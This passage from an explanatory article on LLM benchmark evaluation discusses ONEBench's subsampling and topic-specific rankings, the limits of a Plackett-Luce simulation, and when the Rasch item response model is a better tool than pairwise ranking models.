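The correlations stayed high when Ghosh and colleagues removed 95% of the questions, and also when they kept every question but removed 95% of the systems' results. They infer that evaluations could cost up to 20 times less. The Open LLM Leaderboard datasets contain about 28,000 questions, so 5% still leaves about 1,400, which is plenty to order systems that differ clearly. The same cut to a 30-problem mathematics benchmark would leave one or two problems. Results missing at random are also easier to handle than the gaps on real leaderboards, where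 developers choose what to run.

In a simulation, the true order is known, so a method's ranking can be checked against it. Ghosh and colleagues gave 100 simulated systems evenly spaced average scores, added Gumbel noise, and turned the results into a mixture of raw scores, pass-or-fail marks and paired comparisons. At the widest spacing, their method's ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the true order. The correlation fell to 0.95 with 95% of the results missing and to 0.89 with 99% missing. But the Plackett-Luce model generates rankings in exactly this way, by adding Gumbel noise to a fixed score for each system. The simulation therefore shows that the method recovers the order when the model holds, which may not be the case for real benchmarks.

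#### Rankings for one topic

ONEBench also lets a user request a ranking for a topic, such as neuroscience or vaccines. It finds the most relevant questions and fits the model to those alone. Ghosh and colleagues did this for 40 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one. As a control, they drew the same number of questions at random:

| Questions used | Random questions | Questions on one topic |
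|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The control is essential because, with 100 questions, most of the departure from a perfect correlation would occur even if the topics did not differ. The remaining gap of 0.07 to 0.10 suggests that the order depends on the topic, though some of it may instead reflect where the questions come from. A random draw covers all the source datasets, while the questions on one topic may come mostly from one or two datasets with their own format and metric.

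### When to model the scores instead

A ranking cannot show whether any system is good enough. Suppose A solves 50 of 100 questions and B solves 30. If the evaluator adds 900 questions that both solve, their accuracies rise to 95% and 93%, but their pairwise wins and estimated strengths stay the same. Someone who needs to know how often a system will fail has to model the scores.

For right-or-wrong questions, the usual choice is item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

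$$P(\text{right})=\frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta}+e^{b}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a contest between a system and a question. A system with ability 0 solves 73% of questions of difficulty −1 and 27% of questions of difficulty 1. A system with ability 1 solves 88% of the easier questions and 50% of the harder ones. If the weaker system takes only the easier questions and the stronger one only the harder ones, the weaker system gets the higher raw score, 73% against 50%. The Rasch model can still put them in the right order if enough other systems took both sets. A ranking model could also do this through shared opponents, but it would not predict how many questions either system will solve.

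The Rasch model also shows when fitting strengths to pairwise wins is justified. Given the abilities and the difficulty, it treats answers as independent. The odds that A is right and B wrong, rather than the reverse, are then

$$\frac{e^{\theta_A-b}}{e^{\theta_B-b}}=e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}.$$

The difficulty cancels, so the pairwise wins follow a Bradley-Terry model with strengths $e^{\theta}$. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare one language model's ability in two languages. In the eight-question example, accuracy and the fit to pairwise wins disagreed no matter how often the questions were repeated, so no Rasch model could have produced those proportions.

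When every system answers every question, a Rasch ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so the basic version ranked systems in the same order as accuracy on all four of Hariri and colleagues' benchmarks. Its advantages are that it can handle incomplete results, predict success rates and measure difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a question's failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends on which systems took it. A question that half of the strong systems fail is harder than one that half of the weak systems fail. Estimating difficulty well requires systems with a wide range of abilities.

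Richer versions add a parameter for how sharply each question separates strong systems from weak ones, and another for the chance of guessing right, but the extra parameters do not always help. On BrUMO 2025, the version with guessing had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy, the lowest of all the methods. Competition problems leave little room for lucky guesses, and 30 problems are too few to estimate three parameters for each one well.

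Rankings are the natural choice when the data are people's preferences between answers, or when tasks use metrics with no common scale. When results are recorded as right or wrong for each question, the Rasch model gives more information than a ranking from the same answers. If a lead can be expressed in units of known value, such as minutes saved or errors avoided, an average in those units measures it more directly than a ranking model or the Rasch model.

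Score models have their own restrictive assumptions. A single ability per system, like a single strength, cannot describe a system that is good at mathematics and bad at dialogue. A question's difficulty may also change with the setting, but The Masked Advantage assumes that a question is equally hard in every language it is translated into. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a way to test such assumptions. It aligns the difficulty scales using the questions whose difficulty rank varies least between languages, then looks for questions that are still harder in one language than in English.
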